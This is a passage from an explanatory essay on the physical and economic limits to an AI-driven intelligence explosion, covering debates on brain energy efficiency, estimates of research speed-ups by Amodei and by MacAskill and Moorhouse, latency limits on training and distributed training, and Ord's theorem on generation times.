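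He explains the brain's slowness the same way. Computer chips switch about a million times faster than neurons fire, but a computer built like a brain and running at that speed would use about 10 megawatts. If it were also the size of a brain, it would be hotter than the surface of the Sun.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, answers that these energy requirements come from particular designs. A reliable bit does need more energy while the computer stores it, but a well-designed machine could recover most of that energy when it erased the bit. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. DaemonicSigil accepts that nobody may ever build such machines cheaply, but says the obstacle would then be engineering, not thermodynamics.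 Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which don't recover this energy, and agreed that he should say so more consistently.

The claim about wires held up less well. Cannell's model gives a lower bound of 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the paper on explosive growth, suggested testing this on an ordinary cable, although he doubted that a cable would break the bound. A commenter called spxtr calculated that a one-watt signal in 100 metres of coaxial cable would lose 0.906 watts as heat and could carry about 160 billion bits per second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's bound. The result shows that the bound isn't a law of physics, but a thick cable is a poor guide to what engineers can fit on a chip.

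These exchanges were part of a prize contest for technical arguments about Cannell's article. Its organiser, who describes himself as a layman, had given a talk on Cannell's view. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he writes that he has become much more sceptical and that the model of wires is probably invalid, though he still finds many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in computer design sensible. The physicist Jess Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain computes near the Landauer limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). He noted that some biological systems use billions of molecules to communicate roughly five bits.

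The two sides roughly agree about conventional chips. Cannell puts the graphics chips of 2021 within one or two orders of magnitude of their practical limits, and Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about two for the present kind of chip. They disagree about the remaining four orders of magnitude, which would require a new kind of computer. Cannell thinks an AI only slightly smarter than people couldn't design and build one soon. His argument therefore makes a sudden jump in hardware less likely, but doesn't rule out a later one.

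Other readers questioned how much energy efficiency matters. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, one compared brains to birds, which fly a long way per calorie, and computers to planes, which burn far more energy but get from New York to London much sooner. Another pointed out that an AI worker whose energy cost $2,000 a year would be very cheap. Cannell agreed that a human worker costs 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy involved, and that the main shortage at the time was knowledge of the right algorithms.

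Even if the brain were already as efficient as physics allows, the economy could still grow a great deal. Cannell himself calculates that computers as efficient as the brain could run up to a trillion human-scale agents on roughly the world's near-future power supply, and he expects this to increase output at least a hundredfold. The sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 1.7 × 10^16 such agents at 10 watts each. That is about a sixth of the 10^17 workers that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated, a difference too small to affect their argument much.

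### How far and how fast

In the discussion below *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a commenter suggested that an AI could get around any limit on efficiency by making more chips. Cannell answered that Nvidia would need time to increase its output even tenfold. The time needed to expand production doesn't depend on how far chips are from the Landauer limit.

Erdil and Besiroglu describe the physical objection as partly about how quickly production can expand, but their figures are amounts of energy and computing, which don't show how fast a transition could go. Computers are also already close to the first limit they list, the speed of light. Signals in a computer's wires travel at about half that speed, so better engineering could at most double the signals' speed.

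Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that the important quantity is the return on reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves by using its abilities to improve itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and because some of these appeared only after a delay, the reaction took two minutes to double. With the same multiplication and the same amount of uranium left to split, but no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

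A process with no ceiling can still be slow. Yampolskiy answers Walsh's argument from diminishing returns with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms keep shrinking while the total grows without limit. But an AI whose capability started at 1 and grew by the next term each month would take just over a thousand years to reach 10.

A distant limit can still remove one reason to expect slow progress. In logistic growth, the simplest model of growth towards a ceiling, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, growth runs at 99% of its original rate, and it drops to half only at the halfway point. Over the 43 doublings of the software climb, the ceiling would slow growth by less than 2% until the last six doublings.

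If growth is faster than exponential, the height of the ceiling does affect the speed. In a hyperbolic model with r = 2, the growth rate rises in proportion to capability, so a ceiling ten times as high allows a maximum growth rate ten times as high. Davidson and colleagues likewise write that very high limits could allow an extreme maximum pace. That requires growth to keep accelerating, but Ord expects faster-than-exponential progress to end when the time between AI generations can't get any shorter, which could happen well below the ceiling.

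Erdil and Besiroglu make a separate argument that the transition could be fast. They estimate that the hardware to match one human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If AI running on it could do an average worker's job, their model gives growth above 30% a year in an economy that invests at least a fifth of its output. Delays of a few years between investing and getting the new workers reduce the growth rate only slightly. However, the calculation assumes that hardware prices stay constant while demand for chips rises enormously, and Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary that such demand could push prices up.

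The model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* combines a ceiling on progress with assumptions about speed. It gives about a 60% chance that, once AI can do AI research by itself, better software will produce at least three years of AI progress in a year or less, and about a 20% chance that it will produce at least ten. One year of recent progress equals one order of magnitude, so the model's lowest ceiling, six orders of magnitude, would allow the three-year jump but rule out the ten-year one.

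## The view that progress will be fast but bounded

A third group of writers thinks physical limits rule out a transformation in days or weeks but allow decades of progress in a few years. They accept Kelly's point that experiments take time, and they also accept that growth is still far from any ceiling.

Many AI researchers seem to hold some version of this view. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them about the period after machines reach a high, human-like level of ability. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technology would advance dramatically faster within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. These answers are opinions, but two other works estimate the pace, one for biology and one for technology as a whole, and both arrive at a speed-up of about ten times.

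### Marginal returns to intelligence

The estimate for biology comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in October 2024. He imagines an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and direct people. He asks what would happen in the five to ten years after such a system appeared.

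Economists use "marginal return" for the extra output that a little more of one input brings. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence: how much would being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He lists five factors that limit intelligence or have to accompany it:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Amodei extends Kelly's point about slow cells to building hardware and dealing with people. Many experiments have to follow one another, so a project such as curing a cancer may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce.
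- **Need for data.** Like Kelly, Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where greater intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, measurements 1,000 times as precise extend a forecast by only 20 days.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow the use of technologies that already work. His examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
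- **Physical laws.** Besides the speed of light and the Landauer limit, he lists the number of transistors that fit in a square centimetre of chip before they become unreliable.

His estimate for biology depends mainly on how long experiments take and how many have to happen in sequence, and hardly at all on physical laws.

Amodei expects most of these factors to weaken over time, with only the physical laws remaining absolute. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, and better science might make some clinical trials smaller or unnecessary. Intelligence would therefore achieve much less in the first year than in the tenth.

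### The estimate for biology

Amodei starts from the claim that a few discoveries drive most of biology. He counts about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and credits these with more than half of the field's progress. Examples are genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a method for editing genes. He thinks more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for four reasons:

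- A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which points to skill more than to long searches.
- Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
- The successful projects were often small and short of money.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

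If everything else in medicine follows from these discoveries, a tenfold increase in their rate would give 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. Amodei, who has worked as a biologist, presents this as a guess.

The second reason may not be enough to support his conclusion. Discoveries might come more slowly once AI had worked through the backlog of overlooked ideas like CRISPR. Turning a discovery into a medicine also takes time. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut chosen stretches of DNA, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in 2023.

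In response to the second problem, Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A small benefit is hard to tell apart from chance, and halving the benefit roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. When a product works very well, approval can be quick. The mRNA vaccines for COVID took nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If an effective drug took about a year from start to finish, developers could make several attempts within his period.

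He stops at ten times because he thinks extra intelligence can't remove some delays. He is open to 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one, although both would be a hundredfold speed-up or more. Suppose a treatment needs four rounds of experiments, each lasting a year and building on the last. Running a thousand such projects side by side would produce more treatments than running one, but they would still take four years.

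### What Amodei wrote in 2026

In 2024, Amodei thought that AI would probably help to build better AI, but that this would matter less than people might imagine because other factors would limit what the better AI could do. He sounded less cautious in June 2026, when he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI helping to build better AI "may supercharge" economic growth that is already very fast.

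He also put more emphasis on regulation. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. He writes that AI simulation or analysis may soon replace many of the slow experiments it requires, such as toxicity tests in several animal species. Outside AI, he worries more that regulators will hold back progress than that they will miss important risks. The essay is about policy, so it concentrates on delays that governments can change.

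None of this tests his estimate, because by his own account the five to ten years haven't begun. In January 2026 he wrote that the kind of AI he has in mind could be two years away, as Semafor reported.

### A century of technology in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the estimate for technology as a whole. It first calculates how much research effort a century of progress in a decade would take, and then asks whether AI could supply it. The first part uses an equation from economics:

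growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, measured by how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. S is research effort, and α is a constant. The exponent λ is 0.75. It is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. The exponent β is 2.4 and represents ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances. Both values come from economists' work on the period from 1930 to 2015.

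The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Research effort normally grows by about 4% a year. In the long run, technology then grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century of this multiplies A by about 3.5.
2. To make technology advance ten times as fast immediately, research effort has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
3. To keep up that pace while ideas become harder to find, effort then has to grow by 40% a year, ten times its normal rate. Over a decade, this is a 29-fold increase.
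4. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives about 620.

MacAskill and Moorhouse find that if effort grows steadily, without the initial jump, it has to double every year, which multiplies it by about 1,000 in a decade.

They estimate the supply from recent trends in AI, measuring "AI research effort" by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. The decade starts when AI as a whole contributes as much to research as people do.

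| Yearly growth | Recent trend | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.5× | none | 2× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3× | 2.5× | 5× |
| Computing power for running AI | 2.5× | 2× | 2.5× |
| AI research effort | at least 25× | 5× | 25× |
| Total over the decade | – | 10 million× | 100 trillion× |

The conservative scenario assumes that power shortages have stopped the growth of training runs and that AI doesn't accelerate its own software research. They calculate that this scenario would still produce more than 300 years of technological progress in the decade. Solving the equation directly gives slightly lower figures, about 280 years of progress for the ten-millionfold increase and about 80 for the thousandfold one.

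### The discount for physical work

The calculation so far treats research as pure thought. To include experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace S with C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical labour and capital. The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of research spending in US National Science Foundation data. If P doesn't grow, an immediate tenfold speed-up needs about 80 times as much thinking, instead of 21.5 times. To maintain that pace, thinking then has to grow about 43% faster than in the original calculation.

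They round the 3.73 up to 10 to be cautious, which raises the requirement from 1,000 to 10,000. But over the whole decade, their formula requires a 9,800-fold increase in C for a 620-fold increase in S, so the rounding adds little margin. They then compare the 10,000 with a ten-billionfold increase in AI research effort. Their own table gives ten million for the conservative scenario, but that is still 1,000 times the requirement.

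They also argue that a few slow fields wouldn't hold back overall progress. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply the century of progress. They acknowledge, however, that a very productive industry can shrink as a share of the economy and so add less to overall growth. This happened to farming in the twentieth century, and it now accounts for less than 1% of US output.

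### Objections from sceptics

A sceptic can object that the discount is a guess. The 70% figure is the share of research organisations' spending that goes to labour, and it doesn't measure how well thinking can replace experiments. If thinking and experiments alternate, and experiments take the other 30% of the time, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at a factor of 3.3, so a century of progress takes at least 30 years. The paper's formula has no such cap, because under it enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment.

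In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a similar objection, which they credit to Phil Trammell. AI researchers might finish the tasks that can run in parallel and then have almost nothing useful left to do except wait for experiments. To represent this, they make the growth rate of technology proportional to the logarithm of research effort. A ten-millionfold increase in effort then raises growth to 19.6% a year, above the roughly 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up. This calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear" with that included. If β is again 2.4, the decade brings only about 38 years of progress.

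Other sceptics doubt that much greater intelligence is possible or useful. The economist Noah Smith discusses them in a 2026 essay on his blog Noahpinion. The AI researcher François Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes hardly any difference. Clifford Sosin argues, much as Kelly does, that better reasoning doesn't produce new facts. Smith thinks AI is already smarter than people in many ways, but he notes that daily life and employment have changed little.

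Chollet's argument is a bigger problem for Amodei's estimate than for the century-in-a-decade calculation. Amodei expects discoveries partly because AI would see connections that scientists miss, whereas the calculation needs only a very large number of researchers about as good as today's. Smith himself expects large gains from running more copies of an AI system, which companies can do by building more data centres. Sosin's argument applies to both estimates.

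### Objections from those who expect a faster takeoff

People who expect a faster takeoff think these estimates understate what better minds could do with the same experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They write that if equipment were scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research to design the most useful experiments. They estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce the protein structures that AlphaFold predicted in one year, though laboratory work also reveals details that the predictions leave out. If better minds could do more with the same experiments, the 0.7 would be too low, and it might rise as AI learned to replace more of the physical work.

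Solving the equation with different inputs shows how much each of these disputes matters. The conservative scenario applies except where the table states otherwise.

| Assumption | Time for a century of progress |
|---|---|
| Thinking counts for 100% of research | 5.5 years |
| Thinking counts for 70% | 7.4 years |
| Thinking counts for 50% | 10 years |
| Thinking counts for 22%, and AI effort stops growing after ten years | 50 years |
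| Logarithmic returns with no separate discount, and AI effort stops growing after ten years | 53 years |
| Thinking counts for 70%, in the aggressive scenario | 4 years |
| Thinking counts for 70%, and AI effort grows ten-millionfold in one year | 1 year |

The 70% figure could be far too high or far too low without changing the result much. Even if experiments didn't matter at all, the century of progress would still take more than five years, so people who expect a takeoff within a year must also assume that AI research effort grows far faster than in the aggressive scenario. Sceptics who expect the century of progress to take fifty years must assume that thinking counts for less than a quarter of research, or that the benefit of extra researchers fades as quickly as in the logarithmic version.

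The equation also sets no minimum time for an experiment, so the one-year result leaves out the delays that Amodei considers unavoidable. A treatment that needs four successive rounds of year-long experiments would still take four years. A century of progress in one year would therefore have to come from fields where experiments are quick or unnecessary.

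## What signal delay costs inside computers and between them

In fields where experiments are quick or unnecessary, most of the work left for AI is computing. The speed of light sets a minimum time for every step in which one part of a computer waits for a signal from another. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), or about 10 centimetres in one cycle of a 3-gigahertz chip. Signals in wires travel at about half that speed, so a signal that has to return within the same cycle can reach only 2.5 centimetres, a little less than the width of the largest ordinary chips.

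Over longer distances, computers send signals as light through optical fibre, which travels a kilometre in about 5 microseconds (millionths of a second). At that speed, a signal crosses a 100-metre computer hall in half a microsecond and reaches the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away, in 100 milliseconds.

### How much of the delay is due to light

Latency, the delay between sending a signal and its arrival, is longer than light's travel time because memory, switches and chips add their own delays. Fetching a number from a computer's main memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, although light could travel the roughly 10 centimetres to the memory and back in less than 1 nanosecond.

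Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, measured how long an NVIDIA A100 chip takes to multiply two matrices (grids of numbers), the main operation in AI models. However small the matrices, it took at least about 4.5 microseconds because of overheads in the standard software. They put the time for a single message over InfiniBand, a network for supercomputers, at about one microsecond, and the time to add up results across eight chips in one server at about ten microseconds.

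Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of 23 data centres in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The fibre would delay a signal by 24 milliseconds, and the switches would add only about 28 microseconds at each site.

| Step | Rough distance | Light's travel time in a vacuum | Actual delay | Share due to light |
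|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest matrix multiplication on a chip | 3 cm | 0.1 nanoseconds | 4.5 microseconds | 0.002% |
| Adding up results within a server | 1 m | 3.3 nanoseconds | 10 microseconds | 0.03% |
| Message across a hall | 100 m | 0.33 microseconds | 1.5 microseconds | 22% |
| Signal through Epoch AI's network | 4,800 km | 16 milliseconds | 24.6 milliseconds | 65% |
| Signal to the far side of the Earth | 20,000 km | 67 milliseconds | at least 100 milliseconds | at most 67% |

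Better engineering could therefore greatly shorten the delays inside a machine, but there is much less to gain over thousands of kilometres. Even a hollow fibre, in which light travels at nearly its speed in a vacuum, would cut the delay by only about a third.

### Why training has a minimum duration

An AI model learns through a long series of small corrections. The computers run a batch of text through the model, calculate how to change its parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) to improve its predictions, and then update them. The next batch can't start until this update is finished, because it runs through the corrected model. Within each batch, signals pass through the model's layers in order, then back again. Extra chips can share the work within each of these steps, but the steps must still happen one after another.

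Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model has two matrix multiplications per layer on the way forward and two on the way back, which gives

minimum duration = number of batches × 4 × number of layers × latency per multiplication

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 layers and 9 microseconds per multiplication, covering both the chip and the network, so one batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. At that speed, a three-month run can process at most about 2.2 billion batches. With four million tokens (word fragments) per batch, that is almost 9 quadrillion tokens, enough to train a model with 440 trillion parameters under a common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The run would take about 2 × 10^31 operations. They call this limit the "latency wall", because adding more chips could not fit a larger run into three months.

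They estimated that with NVIDIA's H100 chips, moving data would start to leave chips idle at about 2 × 10^28 operations, before the wall. Faster networks could postpone this to about 3 × 10^30 operations, where latency itself would start to leave chips idle. At 2024 growth rates, they put 10^28 operations about three years away and the wall about seven. They stressed that the latency figures could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

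The largest possible training run grows with the square of the batch size and shrinks with the square of the latency. A tenfold cut in latency would therefore allow a run 100 times as large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought a cut of that size was about the most that anything like present technology could achieve.

The wall is also far off because a run of that size would keep about three billion H100 chips fully busy for three months and use more than half of the world's electricity.

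The formula also gives the shortest possible time for a smaller run. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run by 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Under the 2024 assumptions, a run of that size could finish in about ten hours if its developer had enough chips. Large runs usually take months, so latency accounts for little of their length.

### Larger batches

The minimum depends heavily on the batch size, because larger batches mean fewer steps. The benefit eventually fades. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) defines the critical batch size as roughly the largest at which doubling the batch still halves the number of steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from 2018 by Sam McCandlish and colleagues for the improvement that one step brings:

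improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

A batch of the critical size gives half the maximum improvement per step. A batch nine times as large gives 90%, so it takes nine times the computing per step to make less than twice the progress.

In 2024 it was unclear how fast the critical size grows as models get larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows slowly, with the sixth root of the computing used in training. They also tried a rule from the Chinese company DeepSeek in which it grows faster, close to the cube root, and this raised the wall to as much as 3 × 10^36 operations. A training run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

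Later work mostly supports larger batches. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) relies on a law that Zhang and colleagues measured, in which the critical batch size grows nearly in proportion to the square root of the number of training tokens. For the run at the latency wall, this law gives batches of about 700 million tokens instead of four million, which would cut the minimum duration from three months to about twelve hours. That is a long extrapolation, since the paper applies the law only up to 152 billion tokens and the run would need almost 60,000 times as many.

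A less speculative batch size is DeepSeek-V3's, which reached 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI. With batches that large, the minimum time for a training run the size of Grok 4's would fall from ten hours to about 40 minutes. But finishing that fast would require more than ten times the computing power of all the AI chips in use in 2025, so a developer would run out of chips long before latency mattered.

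Researchers have also improved the optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes in its parameters. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), models trained with a newer optimiser, Muon, on large batches made smaller prediction errors than models trained with the standard one, AdamW, on smaller batches. The training started with small batches and moved to larger ones early on, which fits McCandlish's finding that the critical batch size rises as a model improves.

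### Training across distant sites

Larger batches also help distant data centres work together, because the sites exchange results less often. Epoch AI's hypothetical network would train a model with 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days, using batches of 1.1 billion tokens. That makes about 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds. If the chips stood idle during the 24-millisecond delay in each update, the run would take about twelve hours longer, or 0.5%. With a ring of fibre around the Earth, the delays would add about four days.

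Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second, is a bigger problem. Sending the corrections for 72 trillion parameters would take almost 200 milliseconds per update, even through links with 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that all the communication would lengthen the run by at most 5%, and that the network would cost less than 1% of the price of building the data centres.

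Companies have tested this on a smaller scale. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres with a round-trip signal delay of 21 milliseconds, and kept over 96% of the efficiency of a single site. Epoch AI gives the distance as 1,000 kilometres, so light in fibre accounts for about half of the delay. NVIDIA hid much of the waiting by sending results in pieces while the chips kept computing. Google also trained Gemini at several sites, with one copy of the model on each group of 4,096 chips, according to the notes in *multicluster training*.

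Ordinary internet connections are too slow for sites to communicate after every update. Google's DiLoCo method lets each site make many updates on its own before the sites merge their models. If they merge after every 100 updates, they need only a hundredth as many exchanges. But the models diverge between merges, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that the merged model gets worse as the interval grows.

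The method has worked for fairly small models. According to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026), a system called Photon trained models with up to 7 billion parameters at as many as five sites on different continents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a later version that trained a 12-billion-parameter model in four American regions, over links so slow that sending a full copy of the model would take 40 to 100 seconds. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI concludes that training a leading model this way is technically feasible, but doubts that the groups attempting it will gather enough computing power this decade.

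### Delay for a mind that thinks faster

Latency also limits how fast a single copy of a trained model can think. A language model produces tokens one after another, and each has to pass through every layer. With the 100 layers and 9 microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, a token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds, so the model could produce about 550 tokens a second, very roughly 150 times as fast as a person speaks. To reach a million times the speed of human speech, it would have to finish each multiplication in about 1.5 nanoseconds. Light travels only 45 centimetres in that time, so neighbouring layers would have to be very close together.

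For a mind a million times faster than ours, the 100 milliseconds a signal takes to reach the far side of the Earth would feel like about 28 hours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the speed of light matters more as minds speed up. Light is about a million times as fast as a passenger jet, so sending a message across the world would feel about as slow to such a mind as flying the same distance feels to a person. He expected fast minds that often work together to move into the same building.

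| Speed-up | 100 m hall | 4,800 km network | Far side of the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.05 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 times | 0.5 milliseconds | 24 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 1 million times | 0.5 seconds | 6 hours 40 minutes | 28 hours |

*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a post on LessWrong from about 2011, compares communication delay with the speed of thought through history. It estimates that for minds a million times faster than human minds, delays would feel roughly as long as they did to people before the telegraph. It predicts that distant groups would then develop separate cultures, as peoples with little contact developed separate languages. A commenter replied that an electronic mind could slow itself down during a long wait.

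A signal delay that seems long to a very fast mind can still add little calendar time to a project. Suppose a project needs 2,000 hours of human thought, about a year's work, and 10,000 message exchanges that must happen one after another. Minds a million times faster than ours would do the thinking in about seven seconds. If they were on opposite sides of the Earth, the exchanges would take 33 minutes, so the project would go about 3,600 times faster instead of a million times. If they were in one building, the exchanges would take about a hundredth of a second.

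Thinking faster also doesn't necessarily mean thinking better. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly. If a simulated mind and its simulated surroundings sped up equally, the mind would make the same decisions sooner. It would notice the change only if it could see the outside world, which would appear to slow down.

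If a mind speeds up but its surroundings don't, it has more time to think about each observation but receives fewer observations per hour of its own time. Hutter suggests that its decisions would be better reasoned but less well informed, and that there may be a limit to what thought can do with so little information. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to find, and a faster player can't improve on it. Hutter doesn't draw a sharp line between speed and intelligence, because many programs find better answers with more computing power.

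Signal delay limits speed directly, but its effect on intelligence is less certain. A large system that takes an hour to answer may give better answers than a small one that takes a second.

### The trade-off between size and unity

A system that has to combine information from all its parts before it acts can respond only as fast as signals can cross it. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, compares this with the human brain, whose response time of about 100 milliseconds reflects its size and the slowness of nerve signals. In 100 milliseconds, light travels 20,000 kilometres through fibre. A computer system spread over half the Earth could therefore collect signals at its centre and send back instructions as quickly as a person responds. To respond a million times faster, the system would have to fit within 20 metres.

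A slower system can be much larger. If it takes ten times as long to respond, it can be ten times as wide in every direction and hold 1,000 times as many parts. A system that acts as a single unit therefore can't be both as large and as fast as possible.

One way around signal delay is to put copies of an AI wherever it needs to react quickly and let them act on predictions without waiting for instructions, but the copies may then disagree. Takahashi cites the CAP theorem from computer science, which says that a system whose parts share data over a network can't guarantee three things at once: that all the parts hold the same data, that every request gets an answer, and that the system keeps working when connections fail. Takahashi accepts that a system can often avoid the problem by waiting for the connection to recover, but waiting slows it down.

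Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) applies the same idea to training. Conventional training keeps every copy of the model identical at every step, so one failed chip can stall all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into groups that train separately, and a central program merges whatever results have arrived. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a single group. The resulting 5-billion-parameter models did about equally well on tests.

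Another experiment used eight groups that ran at different speeds. When the program waited for all eight before each merger, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. When it merged as soon as one group reported, every group stayed busy, but the average score on text tests fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Waiting briefly for more groups to report, without stopping any of them, raised the score to 55.3. Loose coupling can therefore keep chips busy with very little loss in test scores, at least for the models that *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tested, which had at most 9 billion parameters.

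### Many workers at once

Signal delay limits how fast a single chain of steps can run and how closely distant parts can work together. It doesn't limit how many AI workers can run at once if they don't have to consult one another at every step. A million AI researchers, each working on a separate problem, would be slowed very little by being on different continents. If they thought 10 to 100 times as fast as people, as in Amodei's scenario, a message to the far side of the Earth would seem to them to take between one and ten seconds.

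Even if AI researchers thought a million times faster than humans, news of a discovery would reach the other side of the Earth in a little over a day of their subjective time. Human scientists often wait months to read about one another's results.

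## How short the cycle of AI improving AI can become

If signal delay were the only limit, a large training run could finish in hours rather than the months it takes today. But to produce a better AI system, researchers also have to find and test improvements, and sometimes wait for new chips. Ord argues that the generation time, the time one full cycle of this process takes, largely determines how explosive the growth can be, and that most models leave it out.

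### Why continuous growth can reach infinity

In the usual models, capability, A, rises continuously at the rate kA^r. If r is above 1, each doubling takes only 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so capability becomes infinite in a finite time. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings take only 7.7 times as long as the first.

In recent models of AI research, r depends on λ, which represents how much extra researchers help, and β, which represents how quickly ideas become harder to find. Both also appear in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation for technology. If AI does all the research, research labour equals computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Better software therefore increases the research labour that goes into improving software, and r equals 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β.

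Ord points out that A in these models stands for efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not its intelligence. He suggests treating them as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

### Improvement in separate steps

A feedback loop usually works in steps. When a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the howl grows louder about ten times a second. These steps are so short that a continuous model describes them well. The steps in AI research can last months or years, and Ord shows that this changes which kinds of growth are possible.

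If each generation of AI takes a year to build the next, only ten generations fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite at the end, however fast the gains grow. The same is true if a generation takes a minute, because ten years contain about five million minutes. If each generation adds A² to a capability of A, growth is only double exponential, whereas the same rule produces hyperbolic growth in the continuous model.

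Singular growth therefore requires the steps themselves to become shorter. Ord's theorem states that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability add up to infinity.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so the total gain by that date is finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability never rises above a fixed level, however many rounds there are. If the generation times add up to, say, four years and the gains have no finite total, infinitely many rounds finish in that time and carry capability past every level.

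Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Ord gives the example of a loop whose nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability by 2^A. Capability grows extraordinarily fast, but there is no singularity because the times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on add up to infinity. In another loop, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to capability. This loop reaches infinite capability after about a century, because the gains add up to infinity while the total time is finite.

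Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. If every round takes a month and the gains are twofold, then fourfold, then sixteenfold, the doubling time falls from a month to two weeks to one week, and keeps falling towards zero. There is still no singularity, because each round takes a month. Measurements of growth alone can therefore be misleading. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the usual equation would suggest a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in finite time, but the same pattern could continue forever without doing so.

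### Solomonoff's example and a minimum cycle time

Ord illustrates the theorem with a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals, and Solomonoff supposed that AI systems took over the research behind this trend. Each doubling would make the AI systems twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... is four years, at which point the model gives infinite speed.

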